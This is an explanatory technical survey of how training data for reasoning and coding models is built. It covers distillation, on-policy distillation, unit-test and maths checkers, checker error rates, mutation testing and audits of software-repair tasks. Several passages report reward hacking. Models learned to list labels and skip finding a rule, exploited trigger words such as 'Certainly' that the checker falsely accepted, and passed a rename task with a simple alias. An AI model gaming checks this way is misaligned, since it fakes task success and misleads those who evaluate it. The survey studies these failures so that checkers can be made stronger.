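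Before RL, models trained on this data had lower single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) than models trained with STaR. Training on one strategy lowered pass@1 to 9.25%, and training on 64 raised it to only 11.50%. After RL, however, models trained on many strategies outperformed both those trained with plain RL and those trained with STaR before RL on all six benchmarks. Their pass@64 was between 2.26% and 6.55% higher than with plain RL.

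RRV and colleagues offer an explanation based on how much a single RL step can change a model. If the model gives one token a probability of $1-\epsilon$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ and advantage $A$ changes that probability by about $\eta A \epsilon^2$. If the model instead divides the probability equally among $N$ tokens, the change is about $\eta A \frac{1}{N}(1-\frac{1}{N})$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ the first change is $0.0001\,\eta A$, and with $N = 2$ the second is $0.25\,\eta A$, 2,500 times as large. By this account, RL changes a model slowly if the model has learned only one way to begin a solution.

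Training on the self-generated data led to better pass@1 and pass@64 results than training on answers distilled from QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. The self-generated data was also more diverse, with a Vendi Score (roughly the effective number of distinct items in a set) of 13.81, against 10.95 for the distilled data. The strategy prompts may explain these differences as much as the source of the answers does. The main results come from one 3-billion-parameter model, so they are weak evidence about large models.

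### Answers from a stronger teacher

A teacher can solve prompts that the student never solves, which raises $p$ directly. The Chinese company DeepSeek used both approaches with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. It sampled answers from a checkpoint partway through RL, kept the correct and readable ones, and combined about 600,000 of these reasoning examples with about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. It used this set to fine-tune the model that became R1, and then to fine-tune much smaller open models from other developers. These students had no RL. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the students based on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024, a maths competition used as a benchmark.

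Many developers then used R1 as their default teacher. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested this and other common choices in more than 1,000 experiments. For each experiment, they built a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same student (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) on it, and averaged the student's scores on eight maths, code and science benchmarks.

QwQ-32B was the best teacher, even though it was not the strongest model. Students trained on its answers to maths questions averaged 44.2, compared with 41.6 for R1 and 30.6 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. With code questions, the averages were 44.2, 42.3 and 29.0. R1 itself beat QwQ-32B by 9 points on the coding benchmark CodeElo and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance questions. Claude 3.7 was also a worse teacher than R1 in most of the tests. On s1K, a set of about 1,000 questions, a student trained on Claude's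 answers scored 87.0 on the benchmark MATH500, compared with 95.4 for one trained on R1's.

These experiments do not explain why one teacher's text works better than another's, although the length of the reasoning clearly matters. When Guha and colleagues removed the passages in which the teacher reconsidered its work, the average reasoning trace shrank from about 11,600 tokens to 328, and the student's average score on four benchmarks fell from 51.4 to 26.3. This is a crude test because it removed nearly all the working. Removing only the examples longer than 8,192 tokens still lowered the score to 42.3, though part of that drop may be due to having fewer examples.

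Developers can also ask a teacher model for several answers to the same question. Guha and colleagues found that, with the total fixed at 31,600 examples, 16 answers each to about 2,000 questions worked about as well as one answer each to 31,600. For science questions, the average score was 36.2 with 16 answers and 35.0 with one, with standard errors of about half a point. The maths results are less clear, because the paper's main text gives four answers per question as the best choice, while its appendix ranks one answer first, at 41.7, and 16 second, at 40.1. They chose 16 for all three subjects, mainly because it produces a much larger dataset from a fixed supply of questions. The final 1.2 million examples therefore cover only about 75,000 questions.

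### When filtering the answers doesn't pay

*OpenThoughts* also tested whether filtering answers helps when the teacher is strong. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers with R1 for each subject, applied a filter, and trained the student on 31,600 of the answers that passed. For comparison, they also trained it on a random half of the answers and on all 63,200. The table gives the student's average score over all eight benchmarks.

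| Answers used for training | Code questions | Maths questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| A random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Those GPT-4o-mini judged correct | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Those that agreed with the majority | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| Best other filter | 42.3 | 41.1 | 37.5 |

No filter clearly beat training on everything, so the researchers left this step out of their final pipeline. However, the unfiltered set was twice as large. Lambert recommends comparing any selection method with random selection of the same number of answers. On that comparison, the best filter for code scored 2.5 points above the random half, but no filter for maths beat it. The comparison with the full set is still the relevant one for a developer who already has all the answers and enough compute to train on them.

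The best code filter was a small text classifier trained to tell R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's. It did not check whether the code was correct. In a separate experiment with 16,000 examples, keeping only answers that passed unit tests written by a model did not help. The student scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench after training on those answers and 38.5 after training on a random sample.

There are several likely reasons. The judge in the table was GPT-4o-mini, a weaker reasoner than the model it was grading, so it probably rejected many good answers. Filtering also reintroduces the bias towards easy prompts. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a solve rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a solve rate of 30%. A perfect filter then cuts the hard questions from 50% of the dataset to 25%. Losing them matters because *OpenThoughts* found that selecting questions by difficulty or by the length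 of a model's response did help. The best such method raised the average from 39.7 with random selection to 43.0 for code, and from 35.2 to 41.9 for maths.

A model can also learn a lot from examples with wrong answers. A 10,000-token reasoning trace may contain one mistake near the end, and since SFT trains on every token, discarding the trace loses the thousands of good tokens before the mistake. Such examples help most when the student is still learning to write long solutions at all, much as GPT-3 benefited from the flawed Self-Instruct data.

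One result in *OpenThoughts* conflicts with this. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 45.0 when trained on the unverified version of an earlier dataset and 41.9 when trained on the verified version, while a 32-billion-parameter student averaged 62.1 with the unverified version and 64.5 with the verified one. Perhaps the larger student had less to learn about the form of a solution and was hurt more by errors in the unverified data, but this is a guess based on only two sizes.

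The main difference, though, is probably who wrote the answers. Even unfiltered text from a stronger teacher contains information that the student lacks. The gradient formula shows that a student's own unfiltered text adds no such information, so a self-training pipeline has to check its answers. The 2026 results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly. RRV and colleagues discarded every candidate with a wrong final answer and did not train on the unfiltered set for comparison. Thinking Machines, by contrast, used unfiltered self-generated text to keep a model from changing. While training Qwen3-8B on company documents, it mixed in chat answers that the same model had written earlier, which preserved the model's chat skills better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B did.

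### Letting the teacher score the student's own tokens

During SFT, the student predicts each next token after text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text. This mismatch, called exposure bias, exists even when the teacher's answers are perfect. If the student makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no training examples of how to continue from there, so further mistakes become more likely.

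A rough calculation shows how the error grows with the length of the answer. Suppose that at each token the student has a small probability $\epsilon$ of drifting into text unlike its training data, and that it never recovers. An answer of $L$ tokens then contains about $\epsilon L^2/2$ such tokens on average. If the student recovers immediately, the average is only about $\epsilon L$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and $L = 1{,}000$, that is 50 tokens without recovery and 0.1 with it. Lambert takes the $L^2$ and $L$ rates from research on imitation learning in robotics and similar fields, and warns that they are an analogy for language models, not a guarantee.

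On-policy distillation closes this gap by having the student write the answer and the teacher score every token of it. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's text once and computes how probable it would have found each token at that point. The advantage of the student's token $y_t$, as *Muted Distillation* (2026) states it, is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

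The RL update then uses a separate advantage for each token. Suppose the student is writing the interval function and has reached the line that updates the end of the last merged interval. It writes `end`, which begins the faulty version of the line and to which it gave a probability of 0.6. The teacher gives `max` a probability of 0.9 and `end` only 0.02, so the advantage is $\log 0.02 - \log 0.6$, or about −3.4. If the student had written `max`, to which it gave a probability of 0.3, the advantage would have been about +1.1.

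The teacher's score shows which token caused the error, whereas a unit test would give the whole faulty function a single score of 0. Thinking Machines gives a real example in which a student model was asked how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan and treated the question as plain arithmetic, ignoring that ice melts. The tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it was predictable from the preceding text.

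The average of $-A_t$ over the tokens the student might choose is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models. Using more than the one token the student wrote gives a closer estimate of this divergence. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two models on the student's $k$ most likely tokens, which gives more feedback at each position and takes much less computation than comparing their whole vocabularies.

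On-policy distillation can take much less computation than RL. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen3 team for a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after ordinary distillation. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation of the same model raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

Thinking Machines ran its own version, first training Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 *OpenThoughts* prompts, which brought its score to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 training steps. The article estimates that this took between one ninth and one thirtieth of the compute needed to reach 70% with more teacher-written answers. That estimate assumes about 2 million prompts would have been enough, an extrapolation from smaller runs. Ordinary distillation produced most of the improvement in this experiment. On-policy distillation depends on such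 a start because the teacher can reward useful tokens only if the student sometimes writes them.

The teacher also has to suit the student. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the two models need compatible ways of reasoning, and the teacher needs abilities that the student's training has not already covered, so a higher benchmark score alone is not enough. Thinking Machines got slightly better results with Qwen3-8B as the teacher than with the larger Qwen3-32B. The teacher must also supply token probabilities, so a model that returns only text can't serve as a teacher in this way. The two models usually need the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

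Thinking Machines argues that this reward, unlike most reward models, is "unhackable", because a low divergence always means behaviour that is probable under the teacher. But the reward measures only agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher would have written the same bug, the buggy token gets no penalty and may even get a positive advantage. The reverse divergence penalizes the student for writing what the teacher would not but, as *Muted Distillation* points out, not for dropping alternatives that the teacher would have used. A student could therefore end up with one good way to solve a problem where its teacher has several, which would be a poor starting point for further RL if RRV and colleagues are right.

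According to Lambert, developers have nevertheless used the method to train several leading open models, including Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some developers train separate specialists for subjects such as maths and code, then use each one as the teacher for the prompts it handles best. In another variant, a single model is both teacher and student. It writes an answer, receives extra information such as the result of running the code, and then scores the answer's tokens with that information in its context.

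## Checking answers with rules, programs and unit tests

Rejection sampling and RL both rely on a checker, which can accept a wrong answer (a false accept) or reject a right one (a false reject). *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of programming-competition problems, treats a suite of unit tests as a classifier and measures the share of correct programs the suite accepts and the share of incorrect ones it rejects. These two rates apply to any checker and, together with the solve rate, determine what share of the kept answers are right.

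### How errors reach the dataset

Let $p$ be the solve rate, $a$ the share of correct candidates that the check accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. A fraction $pa$ of all candidates is then correct and kept, and a fraction $(1-p)f$ is wrong and kept. The accuracy of the kept set is

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose the model writes 16 functions for the interval task and 4 are correct. The tests cover the sample input and the empty list, but not the case where one interval lies inside another. All 4 correct functions pass, but so do 3 of the 12 wrong ones, which have the same bug as the rejected answer in the earlier preference pair. Here $p = 0.25$, $a = 1$ and $f = 0.25$, so 4 of the 7 kept functions (57%) are correct.

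With the same two rates, the share of kept answers that are right depends on how often the model solves the prompt. At a solve rate of 0.9, 97% of the kept answers are right, but at 0.01 only 4% are. The answers a developer most wants to keep, those to the hardest prompts, are therefore the least reliable.

The formula also means that the check multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $a/f$. The interval tests multiply them by 4, from 1:3 to 4:3. A stricter suite that accepted only half of the correct functions and 5% of the wrong ones would multiply them by 10. The kept set would be 77% correct but would contain 16% of the candidates instead of 44%. For SFT, the stricter suite is often worthwhile, since the developer can sample more candidates.

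### Matching a final answer

A maths checker extracts the final answer from the model's response, usually from a marked place, and puts it into a standard form. It then compares the answer with a reference answer as text, as a number within some tolerance, or by symbolic algebra. If it compares only the text, it rejects "0.5" when the reference is "1/2".

Most errors by rule-based checkers are false rejects, in which the checker rejects a correct answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. In one study, at least 99% of the maths answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of correct answers. In another study, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

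A maths checker's settings strongly affect how many correct answers it accepts. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, probably because its tolerance grew with the size of the number. Checkers that only compare the final answer with a reference also accept right answers that the model reached through a wrong step.

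A small language model can recover some of the correct answers that a rule-based checker rejects. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a fast rule-based checker scores every answer and a lightweight language model reviews the rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that a similar system, TinyV, improved RL results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The TinyV paper does not report how many wrong answers its 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted.

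### Checking format and constraints

Checking whether a response follows an instruction doesn't always require a reference answer. If a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points, valid JSON or fewer than 100 words, a program can check the response by counting, searching or parsing. It can also count the artifacts in the museum answer, but it can't easily check whether they come from different cultures.

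False rejects happen when the prompt leaves a convention open, such as whether "well-known" counts as one word or two. False accepts are more troublesome because a program can measure a property correctly even when the response doesn't do what the prompt asked. For example, three empty bullet points would pass a check for exactly three bullet points. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels that the rule predicted. Models trained with RL on this reward learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

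### Running code against tests

For code, the checker takes a program and a suite of tests, each with an input and an expected result. It runs the program, usually with a time limit, and accepts it if every result matches. The checker can accept a wrong program if the tests lack an input that would expose the bug. It can reject a correct program if an expected result is wrong or the comparison is too strict. For example, an interval function that returns `[(1, 6), (8, 10)]` fails a test that expects `[[1, 6], [8, 10]]` because Python does not treat tuples and lists as equal, even though the task never asked for lists.

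Even well-known test suites have had too few tests. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%.

Programming competitions supply many problems with public solutions, but often without the tests, so developers have models write them. *CodeContests+* (2025) points out that competition problems limit the allowed inputs, and that a test that breaks these limits can cause both kinds of error. For the interval task, an input of [5, 2] would be invalid, and a correct function could do anything with it. The *CodeContests+* system checks each generated input against the problem's limits and sends invalid ones back to the generator with the reason, until all are valid.

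Small inputs also fail to expose slow programs. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) found that 30.0% of the incorrect programs written by three language models failed because they exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of those written by people. Tests for model-written code therefore need some large inputs. *CodeContests-O* (2026) refines its tests over three rounds of feedback and evaluates them on solutions already known to be correct or incorrect.

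Adding tests can also cause correct solutions to be rejected. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) runs each generated suite on known-correct solutions and limits how many of them the new tests may reject. For one problem, the generated tests removed a large group of false accepts while rejecting almost no correct solutions. For another, they caught a false accept, but most correct solutions timed out on the inputs that caught it. Sometimes the tests and the supposedly correct solutions disagree so widely that it is unclear whether many of the tests are wrong or the solutions share a bug that the original tests missed.

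### Testing a software repair

A repair task starts from a code repository with a known fault and a reference fix. The checker applies the candidate's code change and runs two sets of tests, both of which must pass. The fail-to-pass tests must fail on the original code and pass after the reference fix. The regression tests must pass both before and after the reference fix, so they check that the candidate's change hasn't broken features that already worked.

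Tests can meet the fail-to-pass condition, failing before the reference fix and passing after it, and still reject a different valid fix or accept an incomplete one. If the reference fix adds a helper function, for example, a test that looks for this function by name will meet the condition but reject every repair that uses another name.

OpenAI found exactly this fault when it audited SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software issues on which Kim and colleagues measured their coding agent. This is a benchmark, not training data, but developers build many training tasks in the same way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, covers 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description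 in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. In one task the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so many valid solutions fail with an import error.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests cover all three that the original programmers fixed together.
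- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all flawless, about 16% of the benchmark would still be faulty, even though three engineers reviewed every task in 2024 to remove such faults. If an item like the first example were used as an RL task, almost every attempt would get a reward of 0, and the rare successes would teach the model to guess names.

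OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem reviewers chose most often was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. SWE-bench Verified's tests also accept some wrong fixes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker found a known-wrong repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

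### When a model writes the tests

The simplest way to generate tests is to give a model the task and ask for inputs with their expected outputs. Choosing inputs is fairly easy, but predicting the outputs is harder because the model has to work out what a correct program would return without having one to run. When a reference solution exists, the developer can run it on each input and discard any test whose expected output doesn't match, but a test that shares a mistake with the reference will still pass.

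The same problem arises when one model writes both the solution and the tests. Suppose the task says that touching intervals count as overlapping, and the model misses this. It writes a function that keeps [1, 3] and [3, 5] separate, and a test that expects that result. The function passes even though it is wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which two pieces of work based on the same misunderstanding fail on the same inputs. Using a second agent to write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the same misunderstanding, for instance by reading the first agent's code. Two agents running on the same model may share it anyway.

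In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much showing models the code affects the tests they write. They had five models write ten solutions to each task in three Python benchmarks. For each task, they excluded solutions that failed more than half of the reference tests, then kept at most one faulty solution, the one that failed the fewest. The models then wrote tests. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

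Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests a model wrote from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when it wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not eliminate the difference. When Claude Haiku 4.5 could see the code and was told to check its work, it wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the descriptions alone, but those tests caught fewer faults. Both sets of tests ran over 97% of the lines, so the researchers suspect that the expected outputs were the problem. Even 25% is low, partly because the researchers selected faults that are hard to find.

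Their models were mostly small. *TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger coding agents on 300 tasks. Each task had five valid implementations, including the reference, and five invalid ones, all hidden from the agent. The best agent, running on Claude Fable 5.1, wrote tests that accepted 72.67% of the valid alternatives and rejected 79.33% of the invalid implementations. Its tests met the fail-to-pass condition for 59.67% of tasks, but for only 28.00% of tasks did they also classify all the other implementations correctly.

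If those average rates applied to the interval task, with its solve rate of 0.25, 54% of the kept set would be correct. The figure is rough because Li and colleagues selected the invalid programs for variety instead of sampling them from one model. It may still help explain why keeping only code that passed model-written tests gave no benefit over random selection in the *OpenThoughts* experiments.

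Tests that reject most invalid programs can also reject many valid ones. GLM 5.3's tests rejected 86.33% of the invalid programs but accepted only 50.33% of the valid alternatives. In a sample of 286 failures from six agents, half involved faulty checks, such as a test that counted a parser's outputs without looking at their contents. In another 34.6%, the tests missed some behaviour. One suite for comparing poker hands never compared a straight starting with a low ace to three of a kind, so it accepted a program that misread the straight. In the remaining 15.4%, the tests had errors that kept them from running properly.

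### Agreement between solutions and tests

If there is no reference solution, a developer can generate many solutions and many tests and look for agreement between them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, introduced an early version of this. One model writes both, and a program runs every solution on every test. It groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests and gives each group the score

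$$\text{score} = (\text{number of solutions in the group}) \times (\text{number of tests they pass})$$

*CodeT* then takes a solution from the group with the highest score. Suppose there are ten tests for the interval function. Seven have no nested intervals, two have a nested interval and the correct expected output, and one has a nested interval and the faulty function's output. The 4 correct solutions pass nine tests and score 36. The 3 solutions with the nested-interval bug pass eight and score 24, so *CodeT* takes a correct solution.

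Ranking groups of solutions by both their size and the number of tests they pass can help where test counts alone would mislead. In one case reported by Chen and colleagues, a group of 30 faulty solutions passed 226 tests and a group of 61 correct ones passed only 218, but the correct group still ranked higher because it was larger. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the method raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with a single submitted answer from 47.0% to 65.8%. On the much harder CodeContests problems, the share rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

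The method assumes that wrong solutions rarely agree. If 5 of the interval solutions had the same bug, their group would score 40 and beat the correct one. Chen and colleagues found that on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, a weaker model had written a correct solution but another group came first. They attributed about 80% of these cases to the model misunderstanding the problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also found that many solutions had the same underlying error even when they failed on different inputs. Agreement between samples from one model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent solutions.

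Later systems also use disagreement to improve the tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses *CodeT*'s scoring to discard invalid tests. In Li and colleagues' system, three separate agents each write a repair and a test suite. With GPT-5.6 Sol, when one of the three suites was submitted at random, every verdict was correct on 21.00% of tasks. This rose to 27.67% when the system ran each suite on the other agents' repairs, had a reviewer compare the tests with the task description, and let the agents correct the tests. Using five agents instead of three added less than a percentage point.

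### How much error RL tolerates

Checker errors affect RL differently from SFT. In a large group of answers, the mean reward is $pa+(1-p)f$. Subtracting it from the average reward of a correct answer, $a$, and of a wrong answer, $f$, gives the average advantages

$$\bar{A}_{\text{correct}} = (1-p)(a-f), \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{wrong}} = -p\,(a-f)$$

With a perfect checker these would be $1-p$ and $-p$, so the checker's errors multiply the signal by $J = a-f$. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the scale again. The original interval tests have $J = 0.75$. The stricter suite gave cleaner SFT data, but it has $J = 0.45$, so its RL signal is weaker. At $J = 0$ the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero wrong answers get a higher reward on average than correct ones.

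*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and adding random errors to the unit-test results. The table shows its results and others from Gupta and Joshi. The experiments used different tasks, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Errors added to the checker | Accuracy without errors | Accuracy with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Random, $J = 0.3$, mostly false rejects | 20.8% | 16.0% |
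| Python problems | Random, $J = 0.3$, mostly false accepts | 20.8% | 14.6% |
| MATH-500 | Rewards flipped for 40% of questions | 75.85% | 72.02% |
| Arithmetic | False accepts triggered by the opening "Certainly" | 85.6% | 64.3% |
| Arithmetic | False accepts triggered by "python" | 85.6% | 0.6% |

The last two rows show the effect of repeated errors, which the formula leaves out. Random errors average out over many answers, but a real checker tends to make the same error every time. The three faulty interval functions all get a reward of 1, the same as the correct ones, so training makes their bug more probable too. If the model can easily produce something that triggers a false accept, it can learn to produce it instead of solving the task. In the arithmetic experiments, this did not happen when the trigger worked only half the time.

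The evidence on naturally weak tests is mixed. In one study, Gupta and Joshi trained a model on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with its original tests. Wrong programs that passed inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports worse effects after adding problems whose tests were weak, were unverified, or rejected the official solution. Accepting wrong programs and rejecting correct ones both did harm, from stopping improvement early to complete collapse. The results may differ because of how often the model wrote wrong programs that passed, but neither result establishes this.

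The apparent tolerance of random errors may depend on the model. The MATH-500 result is for Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when only 30% of the questions had flipped rewards. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, while Llama models improved little or got worse. A Qwen model can therefore do well with a bad checker for reasons unrelated to the checker, and 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used a Qwen model.

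Most published error rates for checkers come from a fixed set of answers, but the model's answers change during RL. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false accepts and false rejects on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. On MBPP, just 16 answers per task were enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false accepts.

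## Building counterexamples to probe tests and teach fine distinctions

Developers use deliberately wrong answers in two ways. They run a wrong program against a suite of unit tests and add a test if the program passes. They also put wrong answers into the training data, usually as the rejected half of a preference pair. If an answer meant to be wrong is actually right, the new test will reject correct programs, or the preference pair will train the student model away from a good answer.

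### Mutation testing

Suppose the prompt for the interval task now says that touching intervals count as overlapping, but the tests still cover only the sample input and the empty list. A small change to one line of the correct function produces a wrong program:

```python
        if merged and start < merged[-1][1]:
```

The original line had `<=`. The changed function leaves [1, 3] and [3, 5] separate, yet it passes both tests. One more test rejects it:

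```python
assert merge([[1, 3], [3, 5]]) == [[1, 5]]
```

In the earlier example, the old tests accepted 4 correct functions and 3 with the nested-interval bug. If two of those three also fail to merge intervals that touch, the new test rejects them, and 4 of the 5 remaining functions (80%) are correct, up from 4 of 7 (57%). The last wrong function will pass until someone adds a test with a nested interval.

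Software engineers call this method mutation testing. Richard Lipton proposed it as a student in 1971. A tool generates many versions of a working program, called mutants, each with a small change. A test kills a mutant if the mutant fails the test, and the share of mutants that a test suite kills measures the suite's strength. Some mutants can't be killed because they behave exactly like the original. For instance, replacing `if merged` with `if len(merged) > 0` in the interval function never changes the result. No general procedure can recognize all such equivalent mutants.

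Traditional tools make mutants by fixed rules, such as swapping one operator for another, and many of these mutants crash or fail the first test. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, instead gave language models the task, the correct solution and the existing tests, and asked for a subtly buggy version that would still pass those tests. They then ran each surviving mutant on a much larger test suite and counted it as a confirmed fault if it failed any of those tests.

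When Gemini 3.1 Pro could see the original tests, 87.8% of its HumanEval mutants were confirmed faults that those tests had missed, compared with 12.2% when it could not see them and 4.4% for a rule-based tool. GPT-4.1 Mini, the weakest of the five models, reached 31.7% with the tests in view. Feedback from running the code was a good substitute for seeing the tests, as Gemini reached 83.5% without them and 98.2% with them when allowed up to two retries. Seeing the tests did not make the bugs subtler. A typical confirmed fault failed roughly 10% to 30% of the larger suite's tests, whether or not the model had seen the original tests.

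Even the larger suite missed some faults. Sixty-five of Gemini's mutants for the two benchmarks passed every test. One of the researchers reviewed them by hand and classed 49 as real bugs, 9 as equivalent to the original and 7 as ambiguous. One ambiguous case came from a task to merge three dictionaries. The task doesn't specify which value to keep when two of them share a key, so a new test for that case would be unfair unless someone first changed the task.

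Mutants can also help train or direct a model that writes tests. *MIST-RL* (2026) rewards a test-writing model for the mutants its tests kill, and runs each new test only on mutants that earlier tests did not kill. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) alternates between a model that writes mutants and one that writes tests, so each round of tests runs against new faults.

Mutation testing assumes that programmers write programs that are nearly correct. This assumption is less reliable for language models, which can misread a task and write a well-formed program for a different one. Such a program may differ from the reference solution by much more than a small edit.

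### Wrong patches for 17,861 repair tasks

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used wrong patches (sets of code changes) to check training tasks for software repair. Each task has an issue (the problem description that the agent reads), a reference fix and a set of tests. The researchers started with 21,099 tasks from three public datasets (R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE), and 17,861 of them passed the usual fail-to-pass check.

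An agent running on Qwen3.8-27B then examined each of the 17,861 tasks. It had the issue, the reference fix, the tests and a shell in which to run code, and it answered three questions in order:

1. Does the reference fix resolve the issue?
2. Do the tests check what the issue asks for?
3. Does the issue state everything that the tests require?

To answer the second question, the agent wrote patches and ran them through the same scorer that computes the reward during RL. Some patches were plausible but wrong, such as a fix for only the reported case. The agent based these on the issue alone, as a solver would, although it had also read the reference fix. Other patches were correct but implemented differently from the reference fix. The tests were too loose if a wrong patch got full reward, and too restrictive if a correct one got zero.

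| Result | Tasks | Share of 17,861 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too loose | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Tests too restrictive | 3,143 | 17.6% |
| Tests aimed at something other than the issue | 885 | 5.0% |
| Reference fix does not resolve the issue | 926 | 5.2% |
| Failed rewrite or error by the agent | 56 | 0.3% |
| Kept with the original issue | 6,267 | 35.1% |
| Kept with a rewritten issue | 1,233 | 6.9% |

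Some of the loose tests check almost nothing. In one issue from the imaging library Pillow, a function for inverting colours crashes on black-and-white images. The only test that decides the reward calls the function and ignores the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged gets full reward. Another issue is a request to rename the class `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`. The agent left the old class in place and added the line `EnumType = EnumMeta`, and all 20 tests passed.

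The rewards come from running the patches, but a model decided which patches were wrong, and its own notes are the only record of many of these runs. Liu and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound on how permissive the tests are, because failing to find a wrong patch that passes doesn't prove that none exists. The agent could also have called a valid patch wrong, which would make the estimate too high. There is some sign of this, because the same model later reconsidered the 5,351 loose suites and judged 281 not to be weak. Excluding all 281 would lower the share of loose suites only from 30% to 28%.

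The three datasets had different faults. Scale-SWE's developers had a model write each issue from the tests, which should stop the tests from requiring anything unstated. Of the Scale-SWE tasks that survived, 11.8% needed a rewritten issue, compared with 26.6% for SWE-rebench. But matching the issue to the tests doesn't make the tests stricter, and 35.5% of the Scale-SWE tasks had loose tests, which can let a wrong patch pass, compared with 21.8% for SWE-rebench.

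### Repairing the issue or the tests

When the tests check reasonable behaviour that the issue leaves out, the agent can add that behaviour to the issue. In one task from the project-template tool Cookiecutter, the issue reports that the program deletes existing files when a hook (a script that runs during generation) fails. Two of the three fail-to-pass tests also require the program to keep the files when generation stops because of an undefined variable. A patch that fixed only the bug described in the issue passed one of the three tests and got no reward. The rewritten issue requires the program to keep existing files whenever generation stops early.

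The agent may change only the issue text, which must describe the required behaviour without saying how to implement it or naming private functions from the reference fix. No second model or person reviewed the 1,233 rewrites, so some may still reveal part of the solution.

The agent rejects a task when its tests are too restrictive, rather than rewriting the issue to match them. In one task, a program's help text leaves out an option. The test requires the `usage()` function to return the text as a string, so a patch that correctly prints the missing option scores zero. Adding this requirement to the issue would make the task solvable, but it would also turn a request to fix the help text into a request to copy one programmer's design.

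Liu and colleagues separately had the same model strengthen the 5,351 loose suites. The model could see the reference fix, but every new check had to follow from the issue or from the repository's established public behaviour. The new tests had to accept the reference fix and reject the original code. This produced 4,909 strengthened suites (91.7%), with an average of about four new graded tests per task. Some changes only tightened an existing test. One suite contained `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, which appears to check for exactly one item but passes for any non-empty list, because Python treats the 1 as an error message. The model replaced it with a comparison to the exact expected list.

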